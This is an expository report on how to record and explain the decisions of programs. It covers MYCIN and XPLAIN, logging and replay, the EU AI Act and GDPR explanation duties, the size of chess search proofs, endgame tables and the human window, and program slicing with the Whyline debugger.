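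His test case was a program from MIT that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. An earlier version could translate its own code and its trace into English. The translations were accurate but often baffling. After checking a patient for myxedema, a thyroid disease, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set "the factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were bookkeeping, and the variable's name was the only hint that the program was about to cut the dose by a third.

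In the new version, people did not write the advisor directly. They wrote down two bodies of knowledge, and XPLAIN used them to write the advisor:

- The *domain model* holds facts about the world. Low potassium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm. So does digitalis, and the combination can set off a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
- The *domain principles* hold methods. One of them, in outline, is that if some finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

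XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals until it reached operations a computer can carry out. For the goal of anticipating poisoning, it searched the domain model for findings that fit the principle above. It found low potassium and high calcium and wrote a separate check for each. It kept the whole derivation, including the facts that matched at each step, in what Swartout calls the refinement structure.

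When a doctor asked the new advisor why it needed the patient's potassium level, the program used that structure to answer. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both make abnormal heart rhythms more likely, and that these can become dangerous, so it lowers the dose if potassium is low. The earlier version could only have replied that it was checking sensitivities as a step towards beginning therapy, the kind of answer MYCIN gave. When the doctor then asked about calcium, the new program gave a shorter explanation and noted the similarity to potassium.

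The method also exposed a medical error in the earlier advisor, which had treated myxedema as one more condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis. XPLAIN's principle covered only findings whose effects add to those of the drug, and myxedema did not fit. Swartout's team went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis from the body, so the program should have allowed for it in a different calculation. The old trace was an accurate record of what the program did about myxedema, so even a careful reader could not have learned from it that the step was wrong.

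This approach took a great deal of work because someone had to write out the medical knowledge in a form that a program could use. Swartout says that deciding how to represent it was a major part of the effort. XPLAIN rebuilt large portions of the digitalis advisor but left out others, including the calculation of how fast the body clears the drug. XPLAIN could include handwritten code, but it could only translate it into English, as before.

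XPLAIN also could not explain some of its own decisions. When a rule needed a number, it prompted the developer for one. It could tell a doctor that it had multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because the patient's calcium was high, and why high calcium called for a reduction. But it could not explain why the developer had chosen 0.8 rather than 0.7. It also could not explain the requirement that effects add up, which was the test that had caught the myxedema error.

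Swartout considered whether it would be easier to take a finished program and work out its reasons afterwards. He thought this would need the same medical knowledge and would also involve guessing, because more than one line of reasoning can lead to the same code. He suspected there was no easier way to produce explanations based on a real understanding of the program. That is discouraging for a system with thousands of rules, but a short note written when someone adds or changes a rule takes far less work than a derivation and saves much of the later guesswork.

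### What to record

These systems suggest a list of what a program should record if its owners expect someone to ask "why". Each item helps answer a different question, so a log that is excellent for one purpose may be useless for another.

| What to record | The question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the program received them | What did the program take to be true? |
| Version of the program, its rules and its settings | Which rule was in force at the time? |
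| Random seeds, and the position reached in the random sequence | Would the program have done the same thing again? |
| Options considered | Did it look at the alternative at all? |
| Scores | How close was the decision, and what tipped it? |
| Options dropped, with the reason | Why not the alternative? |
| Grounds for each rule | Is the rule a good one, and does it suit this case? |

A user's answer can be ambiguous even when the log stores it exactly. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout watched medical students and fellows use the digitalis advisor. One was unsure how to answer its question about whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because the function was abnormal but not changing. The intended answer was "stable". Another doctor might have typed "unstable" for the same patient, and the log would not have shown that the two had understood the question differently. Storing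 the exact wording of the question with the answer helps.

A log needs to record each rule's version as well as its number. Scott and colleagues print two sessions in which rule 037 appears. In the exchange above, it has four conditions, and the first is the result of the staining test. In the other session, MYCIN reports that rule 037 failed on its first condition, that the organism's category is not yet known. Somebody probably edited the rule between the sessions, although the first display may have left out a condition. Either way, a reader can't tell from a log entry containing only "rule 037" which conditions MYCIN tested.

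The code that produces explanations needs a version too. Programmers built their own knowledge of how MYCIN selected rules into its answering routines, which did not read the selection code itself. A later change to that code could therefore have made the explanations wrong without warning. Swartout makes the same complaint about error messages and other text that programmers write in advance.

A random seed alone is enough only to replay a run from the beginning. To restart partway through, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did with their snapshots, an engineer also needs the program's place in the random sequence, because the program has already drawn some of the numbers.

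Scores can show that one small contribution decided the order of the options. For one patient, MYCIN's list of possible organisms began with E. coli at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.70. MYCIN also stored the running total for E. coli. The doctor had suggested it with a certainty of 0.30, and three rules raised this to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. MYCIN combined two positive certainties *x* and *y* as

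*x* + *y* − *xy*

so a reader can recover what each rule added. Rule 084, which took the total from 0.47 to 0.55, contributed about 0.15, and rule 003 contributed about 0.42 after it. Without rule 084 the total would have been 0.47 + 0.42 − (0.47 × 0.42), or about 0.69. That is level with bacteroides, given the rounding, and possibly just below it. If MYCIN had kept only the final list, nobody could have found this out.

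A record must say why each option was dropped, because an option can be missing from a log for several reasons. In examples from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN did not use rule 116 because it had already established that one of the rule's conditions was false. It did not use rule 178 because it had already established the rule's conclusion with certainty. Rule 112 would have made its reasoning circular. MYCIN needed the category to find the oxygen requirement, the oxygen requirement to get information about an earlier organism, and that information to identify the organism, but rule 112 worked out the category from the identity. A log of successful rules would leave out all three rules without showing why, and Deep Blue's log has gaps of the same kind.

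The reasons for rules are the only item that a running program can't record for itself, so a person has to write them down. A useful entry for the tetracycline rule might include who added it, that it prevents stained teeth, and that a doctor may override it if nothing else will control the infection.

Even a program built from rules can have gaps in its explanations. *History* notes that MYCIN's developers coded parts of its expertise, including some of how it selected drugs, directly in Lisp rather than as rules. TEIRESIAS could not explain those parts. A doctor might therefore have got a full explanation of why MYCIN listed E. coli as a likely cause, but no explanation of why it recommended one drug over another.

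### The case for replay

A defender of complete records can reply that most of this list doesn't need to be stored. If a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, its owners only have to store the inputs, the version and the random seeds. Anyone can then regenerate the options, the scores and the reasons for dropping an option by running the program again with more detailed logging. For a single move by a simple chess program, the record could be a position, a time limit and a version number.

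Replay also removes the need to guess what people will ask, because someone can rerun the program after a question comes up and look for the answer then. Swartout objected to prepared explanations because a programmer has to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. A fixed log has the same weakness, since its designer must choose which details to keep before anyone knows which decision will be disputed.

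Replay's more important advantage is that it can answer questions about things that did not happen. For the Linux kernel, a reader who knows the rule can work out such answers by hand. Replay gives them even for a program whose rules nobody can follow, since an engineer can change one input and run it again. The answer comes from the program itself, so it can't differ from what the program does, as a written explanation can. On this view, a "why" question about a program's behaviour is a set of "what if" questions, and exact replay can answer all of them.

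*Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, offers modern support for the broader idea that a good enough trace explains a system. It describes agents that reason with explicit knowledge and display their traces on screen. In the demonstration, a person asks two simulated robots to find lost keys. One robot asks where he last saw them, and its trace shows that its search plan can't begin without that fact. Like MYCIN's answers to WHY, the trace is convincing because each step means something to the reader. The displays leave out the parts that use machine learning, such as how the robots move, because the designers consider those parts impossible to explain. Replay is the stronger argument because it doesn't have this restriction.

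Exact replay is practical for a small program that runs on one machine and takes all its input from a file, and it gives better answers than a log does. Its difficulty in other cases is not reason enough to dismiss this argument.

### Where replay runs out

Recording everything is impractical for a large search. Deep Blue searched 126 million positions a second, so it would have had to store about 23 billion scores for a three-minute move. Replay avoids the storage but requires keeping a working copy of the program, the software it depends on and sometimes the hardware, for as long as anyone might ask about its decisions. Nobody can replay Deep Blue's searches, because IBM dismantled the machine. Each "what if" question also requires another run, and there are too many to try them all, since even twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,048,576 ways.

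Another limit is hidden state, which is anything that affects the program but isn't in the saved record. Examples include random numbers, the time of day, and a database or outside service that has since changed. A replay can reach the same final result through different steps, so the only safe check is to compare the steps of the two runs, which requires at least a partial trace of the original. Engineers who rely on replay therefore still have a reason to log more than the inputs.

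A "what if" can also lead the program to a point where it needs information that was never recorded. Suppose someone reruns the MYCIN consultation with a round organism instead of a rod. MYCIN would now try Rule 033, which could lead to streptococcus. If another of the rule's conditions depends on a fact about the patient that the original consultation never needed, MYCIN will stop and ask for it. The doctor never gave that answer, and it may be too late to find out. Whoever runs the replay then has to make one up, and the result depends partly on what they choose. The same problem arises whenever a program interacts with people or other programs, since they might have responded differently to a different action.

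When a program uses many processors at once, its decisions can also depend on timing. If two processors find good options almost simultaneously, the one that reports first may affect what the other does next. Order can even change the result of plain arithmetic, because computers round as they go. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A difference that small matters only when two options are tied. Engineers can record the order in which the processors finish and force the replay to follow it, but this slows the program down, which can itself change the order. One altered run is therefore weak evidence about a decision as close as Deep Blue's choice of 26.f4. The later discussion of counterfactual tests covers how many runs are needed.

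Engineers can reduce all of these problems with more money and better tools, but they can't recover a justification that was never in the program. However many times they replayed MYCIN, they would see only that it withholds tetracycline from a patient of 7 and allows it for one of 8, not that the rule exists because the drug can discolour children's teeth. People can often test a rule by its results without knowing the thinking behind it, and for a chess move that may be the best justification available. But someone has to decide which results count. MYCIN did not represent tooth discolouration, which appears some years later, and nobody would have known to look for it without already knowing the reason for the rule.

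### Logging and explaining in European law

European law treats logging and explaining as separate duties. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The stated purposes are to spot risks and major modifications and to let the provider (the company that supplies the system) and its customers monitor how it works, but they do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected.

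The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. It need not include match scores or the other candidates. Someone wrongly matched could learn from a log with only this minimum that the match took place, but not how close it was or why the system picked them rather than somebody else.

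Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. However, the system's provider decides what it can log, so a bank could have to give a customer an explanation that depends on scores its supplier's system doesn't record.

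Article 12 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect a few days earlier. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that this law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by name, including hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It belongs to a different chapter, with an original date of 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's proposal for the delay did not mention it. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal also delayed the rules for deciding which systems those are. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

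An older right is already in force under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found the customer not creditworthy. The customer wanted to know how the check had reached that result.

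The Court held that the company responsible must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. In this report's terms, the Court rejected both the source code and the full execution trace as explanations. It suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

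The suggestion about different data is a "what if". A company can answer it honestly only if it still has the customer's data as the program received it and can run the version that made the decision or calculate its result. If it has since updated its scoring model and kept only the final score, it can tell the customer what would change the result today. That may help someone who plans to apply again, but it does not explain the refusal.

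## Why a chess search is too large to explain by showing it

Suppose Deep Blue still worked, and an engineer could replay one of its searches and print every position it examined. The printout would show every option the program examined and where it dropped each one, much as MYCIN's history tree did for a diagnosis, but it would be too long to read in a lifetime. A mathematical result from 1975 sets a minimum size for any search that proves what the best move is worth, so better programming could not make the printout short. In chess, that minimum soon reaches billions of positions as the search looks more moves ahead.

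### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax scores future positions and works backwards to choose a move. It gets its name because White wants the maximum score and Black wants the minimum. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that a minimax program tries every move because one that looks harmless may lead to an attack many moves later.

In the tree below, White has three moves and Black has two replies to each. The scores are from White's side.

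| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | A is worth 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 (never examined) | B is worth 2 or less |
| C | 6 | 1 | C is worth 1 |

The program starts with A. Black would choose the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3. The program then tries B, where Black's first reply leads to 2. White can't get more than 2 from B, whatever the other reply leads to. Since A already guarantees 3, the program drops B without looking at the other reply, which leads to 9. With C, the first reply leads to 6, which would beat A, so the program has to check the second. The second leads to 1, so the program plays A.

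This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two limits the program tracks as it searches. Alpha is the score White is already sure of getting, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program stops examining a position once it can show that the position's value lies outside these limits. At B, alpha was 3, so the program could stop as soon as it found a 2.

Pruning doesn't change the choice of move, and without it computer chess would have been much weaker. *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024), the online edition of a thesis Aske Plaat wrote in the 1990s, considers a program that examines a million positions a second. In a tournament game, it could look only five or six plies ahead without pruning, and up to twice as far with it.

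Pruning changes what a log can contain. For B, the program has only a bound, "2 or less". B's true value happens to be 2 here, but the program would have recorded the same thing if the unexamined reply had been checkmate. A reader who sees "B: 2" can therefore conclude only that B is at least one point worse than A, not exactly one point worse. The order in which the program examines replies also affects the log. If it had looked at C's replies in the opposite order, the 1 would have ruled C out at once and the 6 would be missing from the log.

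Deep Blue's log for 26.f4 has no scores for the 39 moves that were never its top choice. Its chips used a form of alpha-beta search that tests only whether a position is better or worse than a given score. Campbell and colleagues say that the machine sometimes had to search more than once to get an exact score. It didn't need an exact score to reject a move, so it probably had none to print for most of those 39 moves.

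### What the choice depends on

The principal variation in the small tree is A followed by the reply that leads to 3. Chess programs usually display this line, and it is tempting to treat it as the reason for the move. One can test that by changing the six scores one at a time:

- If the 3 or the 5 becomes 0, A is worth 0 and White plays B.
- If the 2 becomes 4, B is worth 4 and White plays B.
- If the 1 becomes 4, C is worth 4 and White plays C.
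- If the 9 or the 6 changes, White still plays A, however large the change.

So the choice depends on four scores, but the principal variation contains only one of them. The 5 matters even though Black would never allow it, because A would be a bad move if that reply were better for Black. A full log of the search also includes the 6, which doesn't affect the choice.

A decision tree differs from a chess search because the path that one case follows fully accounts for its answer. Baier and Kaisers point out in *Explainable Search* that people find even decision trees easy to interpret only when they are small. But a single case remains easy to follow in a much larger tree, since a balanced tree with 1,024 possible answers needs only ten yes-or-no tests per case. By contrast, Baier and Kaisers say that search trees with thousands of nodes are hard to debug even for the people who designed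 the search algorithm, and that a chess student could not possibly follow one in real time.

### The smallest possible proof

In the small tree, the four scores that matter are enough to prove that White can get 3 and no more. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out how small such a proof can be in general. If every position has *b* moves and the search goes *d* plies deep, the smallest tree that proves the value has

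*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

end positions. The brackets mean that half of *d* is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. A chess position has about 35 moves on average, and a search 12 plies deep covers six moves by each side.

| What someone would have to look at | End positions | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| The complete tree | 3.4 billion billion | 107 billion years |
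| The smallest proof | 3.7 billion | 116 years |
| The part of that proof about one rejected move | 53 million | 20 months |

The formula has two main terms because the proof combines two strategies, as Plaat's thesis explains. White's strategy contains one move for White at each turn and every possible reply by Black. In the small tree, it consists of A and its two replies, worth 3 and 5, and shows that A guarantees White at least 3. Black's strategy contains every move White could make and one reply to each. Here those replies hold A to 3, B to 2 and C to 1, which shows that no other move is better than A. The two strategies share one end position, the one worth 3, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice.

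At 12 plies, each strategy has 35⁶ end positions, or about 1.8 billion, because it branches only on the other side's six turns. A reader who doubts that the move is sound needs White's strategy. A reader who accepts the move's score but expected B needs only the part of Black's strategy that begins with B, which has about 53 million end positions. Identifying the foil therefore makes the job about 70 times smaller than going through both strategies, but looking at one position per second without a break would still take 20 months.

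A program only has to prove that its best move is better than the others, not find the move's exact value. The thesis describes programs that stop once they have this proof. At this depth, however, the proof would be only about 1.4% smaller than a proof of the exact value.

*An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) restates the theorem's conditions: every position must have the same number of moves, and the program must always try the best move first. A program that could do that would not need to search, so real searches examine more than the minimum. But different move orders often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results can avoid searching that position again. Deep Blue did this near the top of its tree, although the chips that searched the last few plies could not. The figure of 3.7 billion is therefore only a rough guide to the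 size of the search.

Some chess positions have short proofs. If White can force checkmate, no other result could be better for White, so the proof doesn't need Black's strategy. Suppose White mates in six moves and Black has two legal replies each time. The complete proof has 32 lines, which a chess book can print. Proofs for quiet positions, in which most legal moves are playable, are too long for anyone to read. The Deep Blue moves that Kasparov found most suspicious came from a quiet position.

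Deep Blue searched chess positions far faster than a person could read them. In three minutes it could search every move to an average depth of 12.2 plies. At its average speed of 126 million positions a second, it could search 3.7 billion in about half a minute. A person who looked at one position a second would need four years to cover one second of search at that speed, and more than ten years at 330 million positions a second, the highest speed it sustained in the match. Debate, in which two programs argue about one branch at a time, may be a way around this problem. It is one of several methods for examining single steps.

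### Complete records that explain little

Deep Blue's scores were only estimates, which might seem to be part of the difficulty. Perhaps experts could explain a move if they knew the exact result of every position. Endgame tables give them this knowledge for some endings by listing every possible position of a few pieces with its correct result or best move.

A program builds such a table backwards. It first finds every checkmate, then every position in which a player can deliver one, then every position in which the opponent can't avoid those, and so on until it has covered every position. During a game, the chess program only has to look up the position on the board.

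Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a database of about four million positions for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Except in a few special positions, the side with the queen can always win, and masters normally expect to do so. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that Thompson took the database to a conference in Toronto in 1977 and invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try to win with the queen. The program defended by choosing whichever move put off defeat for longest. Berliner and Day made many attempts and failed to win, although every position they faced was a win for them.

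Players learn never to separate the defending king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs protection from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but Thompson could not tell them, and the program contained no explanation for any move beyond its entry in the table.

The program played the move because the table listed it as best, and that is a complete account of the mechanism. If the table also stored the distance to defeat, it could be used to explain exactly why the program preferred one move to another, for example because one loses in 27 moves and the other in 22. But the masters lacked a justification in terms they could use in the next position. The program's play showed that their good general rule for this ending had exceptions, but it didn't give them a better rule.

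Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, tried a more difficult ending, queen against two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a perfectly played win that took 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. The researchers suggested that the problem's complexity had awed the others. This is plausible, but the low response is weak evidence because grandmasters have other reasons not to answer a letter. The three requests for privacy are stronger evidence because they came from people who had studied the moves.

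A table can also contain errors that nobody can find by reading it. Michie and Hayes-Michie say that the only known way to check a table is to build another from scratch and compare the two. They set out to do this for queen against two bishops, an ending with about a hundred million positions.

The largest result of this kind covers a whole game. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers, which has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They combined a search from the starting position with tables for every position with ten or fewer pieces. The proof has the same structure as Knuth and Moore's, with one strategy that keeps the first player from losing and another for the second. Its results are exact, and a program that follows it will never lose. But a player who wants to know why one reply keeps the draw will find only more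 branches ending in table entries.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence, used these endings to argue that programmers should aim for more than correct play. People usually judged machine learning by whether it made a program's information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added that the program's user should be able to understand the result.

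Michie and Johnston arrange programs on a scale from those that calculate a great deal and store very little, like a chess search, to those that store a great deal and calculate very little, like Thompson's table. Programs at both ends are hard to understand. A search can print everything it did, but a person can't take in a tree of a million positions, while a table gives only a move. Michie called the range between them the human window, where a program is small enough for a person to memorise and quick enough to work through by hand.

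In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino define the window slightly differently, as the programs a person can both understand and carry out. They compare four ways to play queen against rook.

| Program | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Search from the rules of chess to the end of the game | Yes | No |
| Choose a smaller goal for this kind of position, then search only that far | Yes | Yes |
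| Match the kind of position to a move | Yes, if the kinds make sense to a player | Yes |
| Look up the exact position in a table | No | Yes |

In the first row, Van Emden and Vellino mean that the *program* is easy to understand, because it contains little more than the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other. Nobody can read the trace of its search. Publishing a program's source code may therefore make it transparent in one sense without explaining any of its decisions.

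The second row is closest to how chess players talk. A smaller goal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, which takes a much shorter search than reaching checkmate.

Michie cared about the window because he expected machines outside chess to need human supervisors. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples. In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a mill that rolls hot steel into thin sheet under computer control, with operators standing by to take over if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

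Michie and Johnston say that programmers must sacrifice some performance to stay inside the window, which they think worthwhile because computers keep getting cheaper and people do not. Van Emden and Vellino argue instead that programs in the middle of the scale can be the cheapest, because they avoid both enormous tables and enormous searches. But they admit that for endings like queen against rook this is true only in an idealised market, since the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. Cost alone therefore gives programmers little reason to write a program that a person could follow.

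### What players have learned from the tables

The two masters in the Toronto story were meeting a table for the first time. Players may be able to learn from one with more study, and the best evidence for this comes from the ending of two bishops against a knight. Chess books had said that the knight's side could hold out with a particular defensive set-up, but Thompson's table showed that the bishops win anyway. A. J. Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending, and when researchers later tested him, he had mastered at least part of it, but not all. By then the endgame magazine *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win, which its editor said had come from prolonged work with the table. One of them divided a winning line into five phases.

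This counts against Michie and Johnston's claim that people's mental structures cannot change and only the machine's can. Roycroft learned to see something in those positions that earlier experts had missed. Go is a looser parallel. According to Plaat, human players now study the games of AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and try to learn from its unusual moves. AlphaGo's search did not come close to a complete record of Go, so its games are better evidence that players get ideas from strong play in general than that they get them from tables.

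Researchers have also had some success turning exact results into rules. Alen Shapiro complained in his thesis that earlier programs of this type had produced rules their users couldn't understand. He had chess experts break a problem into smaller parts and supply examples of each, and a program then worked out the rules. These were readable and classified endgame positions correctly. His work shows that a program can be both right and understandable, at least when experts have already provided the main concepts and the task is to classify positions, which is easier than explaining how to play them.

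Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL went further by inventing its own concepts. Michie and Hayes-Michie tested it on working out which arrangements of two kings and a rook are illegal when White is to move. About a third of the 262,144 arrangements are illegal. A table would have to mark each illegal one, but three conditions cover them all: two pieces share a square, the kings stand next to each other, or Black's king is already in check. From just two examples, CIGOL proposed a new relation between the rows the kings stood on, which it labelled p39. The user recognised what it meant and named it "adjacent".

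That is a small example of how a good explanation of a table would look, with a few ideas in place of tens of thousands of entries. But the researchers had deliberately started with an easy problem, and any beginner could have supplied the three conditions. They hoped to do the same for what they called ultra-complex domains, in which no effective human concepts exist and experts can't construct any. Roycroft's results suggest that people can at least partly master two bishops against a knight. For queen against two bishops, we can't tell from the grandmasters' three private replies whether a short description exists that nobody has found, or whether the winning moves follow no pattern simple enough for a person to learn.

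## Cutting a program's trace down to the steps that mattered

Most software, such as a paint program or a payroll system, carries out one step after another rather than searching through possible futures. A few seconds of this can produce millions of steps, most of which have nothing to do with any one result. If a line on the screen is black when it should be blue, nobody needs to read the steps that opened the window and drew the menus. The difficulty is finding the steps that matter without reading the rest.

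### Working backwards from one result

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) described a way to do this using a program's text. Its example is a short program that reads some numbers and prints two results. In the version below, the last three columns show how each line depends on the others.

| Line | Instruction | Sets | Uses | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read X and Y | X, Y | | Always |
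| 2 | Set TOTAL to 0 | TOTAL | | Always |
| 3 | Set SUM to 0 | SUM | | Always |
| 4 | Test whether X is 1 or less | | X | Always |
| 5 | Set SUM to Y | SUM | Y | If the test succeeds |
| 6 | Read Z | Z | | If the test fails |
| 7 | Set TOTAL to X times Y | TOTAL | X, Y | If the test fails |
| 8 | Print TOTAL and SUM | | TOTAL, SUM | Always |

Suppose the printed TOTAL looks wrong. Only lines 2 and 7 set it. Line 7 uses X and Y, which come from line 1, and runs only if the test on line 4 fails. That test also uses X. TOTAL therefore depends only on lines 1, 2, 4 and 7, and a programmer looking for the mistake can ignore lines 3, 5 and 6.

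Weiser called the remaining lines a slice. This slice is a working program that gives TOTAL the same value as the full program does, for every input on which the full program finishes.

A slicer that follows dependencies can keep lines that make no difference. For example, it would keep a line that replaced X with X + 0, because that line sets X. Slicers keep any line that might matter because, as Weiser pointed out, no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. Such an algorithm would have to recognise every case in which two different pieces of code have the same effect.

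Programmers seem to do something similar in their heads. Weiser gave 21 experienced programmers three programs to debug, each 75 to 150 lines long. He then showed them fragments of code with the variable names changed and asked which ones the programs had used. They recognised the slice that led to the bug in almost half of 63 cases, about as often as blocks of neighbouring lines and much more often than other scattered lines.

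### How much is left

Weiser's first slicer reduced a 380-line program to slices averaging 100 lines, but it could remove almost nothing from a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices, because nearly every line affected the product. He also sliced a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had about 500 statements, and 115 of them appeared in every substantial slice. Most of these were in the part that reads the text to be translated, because almost everything else depends on that part.

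Slices of larger programs can also be far too long for someone who wants to know about one result. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers every slice of 43 programs, the longest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. A slice of that proportion from the longest program would have about 45,000 lines.

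These slices are large partly because they have to cover every possible run of the program, while a person usually asks about one run. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, proposed using the trace of that run. Their method, dynamic slicing, follows only the dependencies that occurred. It can also track each item in a list separately, because the trace shows which item the program read or changed at each step.

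They tried this on a 15-line program that sorts a list into ascending order, with the list 2, 4 as input. An ordinary slice, which treats the list as a single variable, would keep all 15 lines. The dynamic slice for the second number in the sorted list keeps only the two lines that read and print the list. The program never changed that number, so its final value came straight from the input.

This example also shows that dynamic slicing can miss why a value stayed where it was. The 4 stayed in second place because the program compared it with the 2 and found that it wasn't smaller. If it had been smaller, the program would have swapped the two numbers. The slice correctly shows where the 4 came from, but it leaves out the comparison because the comparison didn't change the second number.

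### Asking about something on the screen

A person using a slicer must first choose a variable and a line of code, but someone who sees a wrong colour on the screen may not know which to choose. Amy Ko and Brad Myers, then at Carnegie Mellon University, found that developers' first guesses about the cause of a problem were wrong almost 90% of the time. They built the Whyline, a tool that starts from what the program displayed.

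*Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) describes a version of the Whyline for Java programs. It records a run of the program, and the user then moves a slider to the moment of interest, clicks on something in the program's output and chooses a question from a menu. In one example, a paint program draws a line in the wrong colour, and the user clicks on the line and asks why. The Whyline uses dynamic slicing to trace the colour back to the instruction that created it, where the user can see that the programmer set the amount of blue from the paint program's green slider.

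The Whyline shows the slice gradually, starting with the most recent relevant step and adding earlier ones as the user asks for them. It also hides steps inside code that the user neither wrote nor referred to, on the assumption that the mistake is probably elsewhere.

Recording a run takes time and space. A Java compiler that normally needed 2 seconds to compile a 2,810-line file took 17 seconds while the Whyline recorded it, and the trace contained 35 million events. Ko and Myers say the method isn't practical for runs longer than a few minutes.

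### Why something didn't happen

The Whyline also answers questions about things that didn't happen, such as the swap in the sorting program. Ko and Myers explain how with code that sets the background colour of a text box. In outline, it works like this:

```
1  if the entry is invalid
2      if the box is enabled
3          set the background to red
4      otherwise
5          set the background to grey
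6  if the override is on
7      set the background to black
```

A user types an invalid entry, sees a grey box and asks why it isn't red. The Whyline then takes these steps:

1. It searches the code for instructions that could have made the box red. Here the only one is line 3.
2. It checks the trace to see whether line 3 ran. If it did, either the box was red after all and the user misread the screen, or a later instruction replaced the colour.
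3. If line 3 didn't run, the Whyline checks whether the procedure that contains it ran. If not, it looks for every place in the code that could have started the procedure and works out why the program didn't reach any of them.
4. If the procedure did run, the Whyline finds the test that made the program skip line 3, and traces the values in that test back to their sources.

Here, the search ends at line 2 because the box wasn't enabled. The trace alone couldn't provide this answer, because line 3 never ran and so isn't in it. The Whyline therefore stores the program's code along with the trace, including code that never ran. MYCIN also needed its unused rules to answer a doctor who asked why it had ruled out streptococcus.

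The answer can still be incomplete. Suppose the override was also on, making the box black. Line 3 still didn't run, so the steps above lead to the same answer, that the box wasn't enabled. But enabling the box will still leave it black, because line 7 will replace the red. Ko and Myers acknowledge that "why didn't" answers are possible explanations, not definitive ones.

### Does it help people?

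Ko and Myers tested three versions of the Whyline. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) presents the earliest version, which worked with Alice, a system for making 3D animations. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009) reports the last study, in which people looked for two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for drawing software designs.

| Task | With the Whyline | Without it | Result |
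|---|---|---|---|
| Build a Pac-Man game in Alice | 5 people | 4 people from an earlier study | Averages of 3.2 and 2.25 tasks finished out of 6 |
| Find the colour bug in the paint program | 9 people, mostly novices | 18 experts from an earlier study | Median times of 4 and 10 minutes |
| Find out how to remove a checkbox from ArgoUML | 10 people | 10 people | 10 and 3 succeeded |
| Find out why a list in ArgoUML omitted an item | The same 10 | The same 10 | 4 and 0 succeeded |

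In the Alice study, six debugging problems came up both with and without the Whyline, and people who had it solved them 7.8 times faster on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were very few participants and the researchers improved the tool between sessions. The comparison groups in both the Alice and paint studies also came from earlier research.

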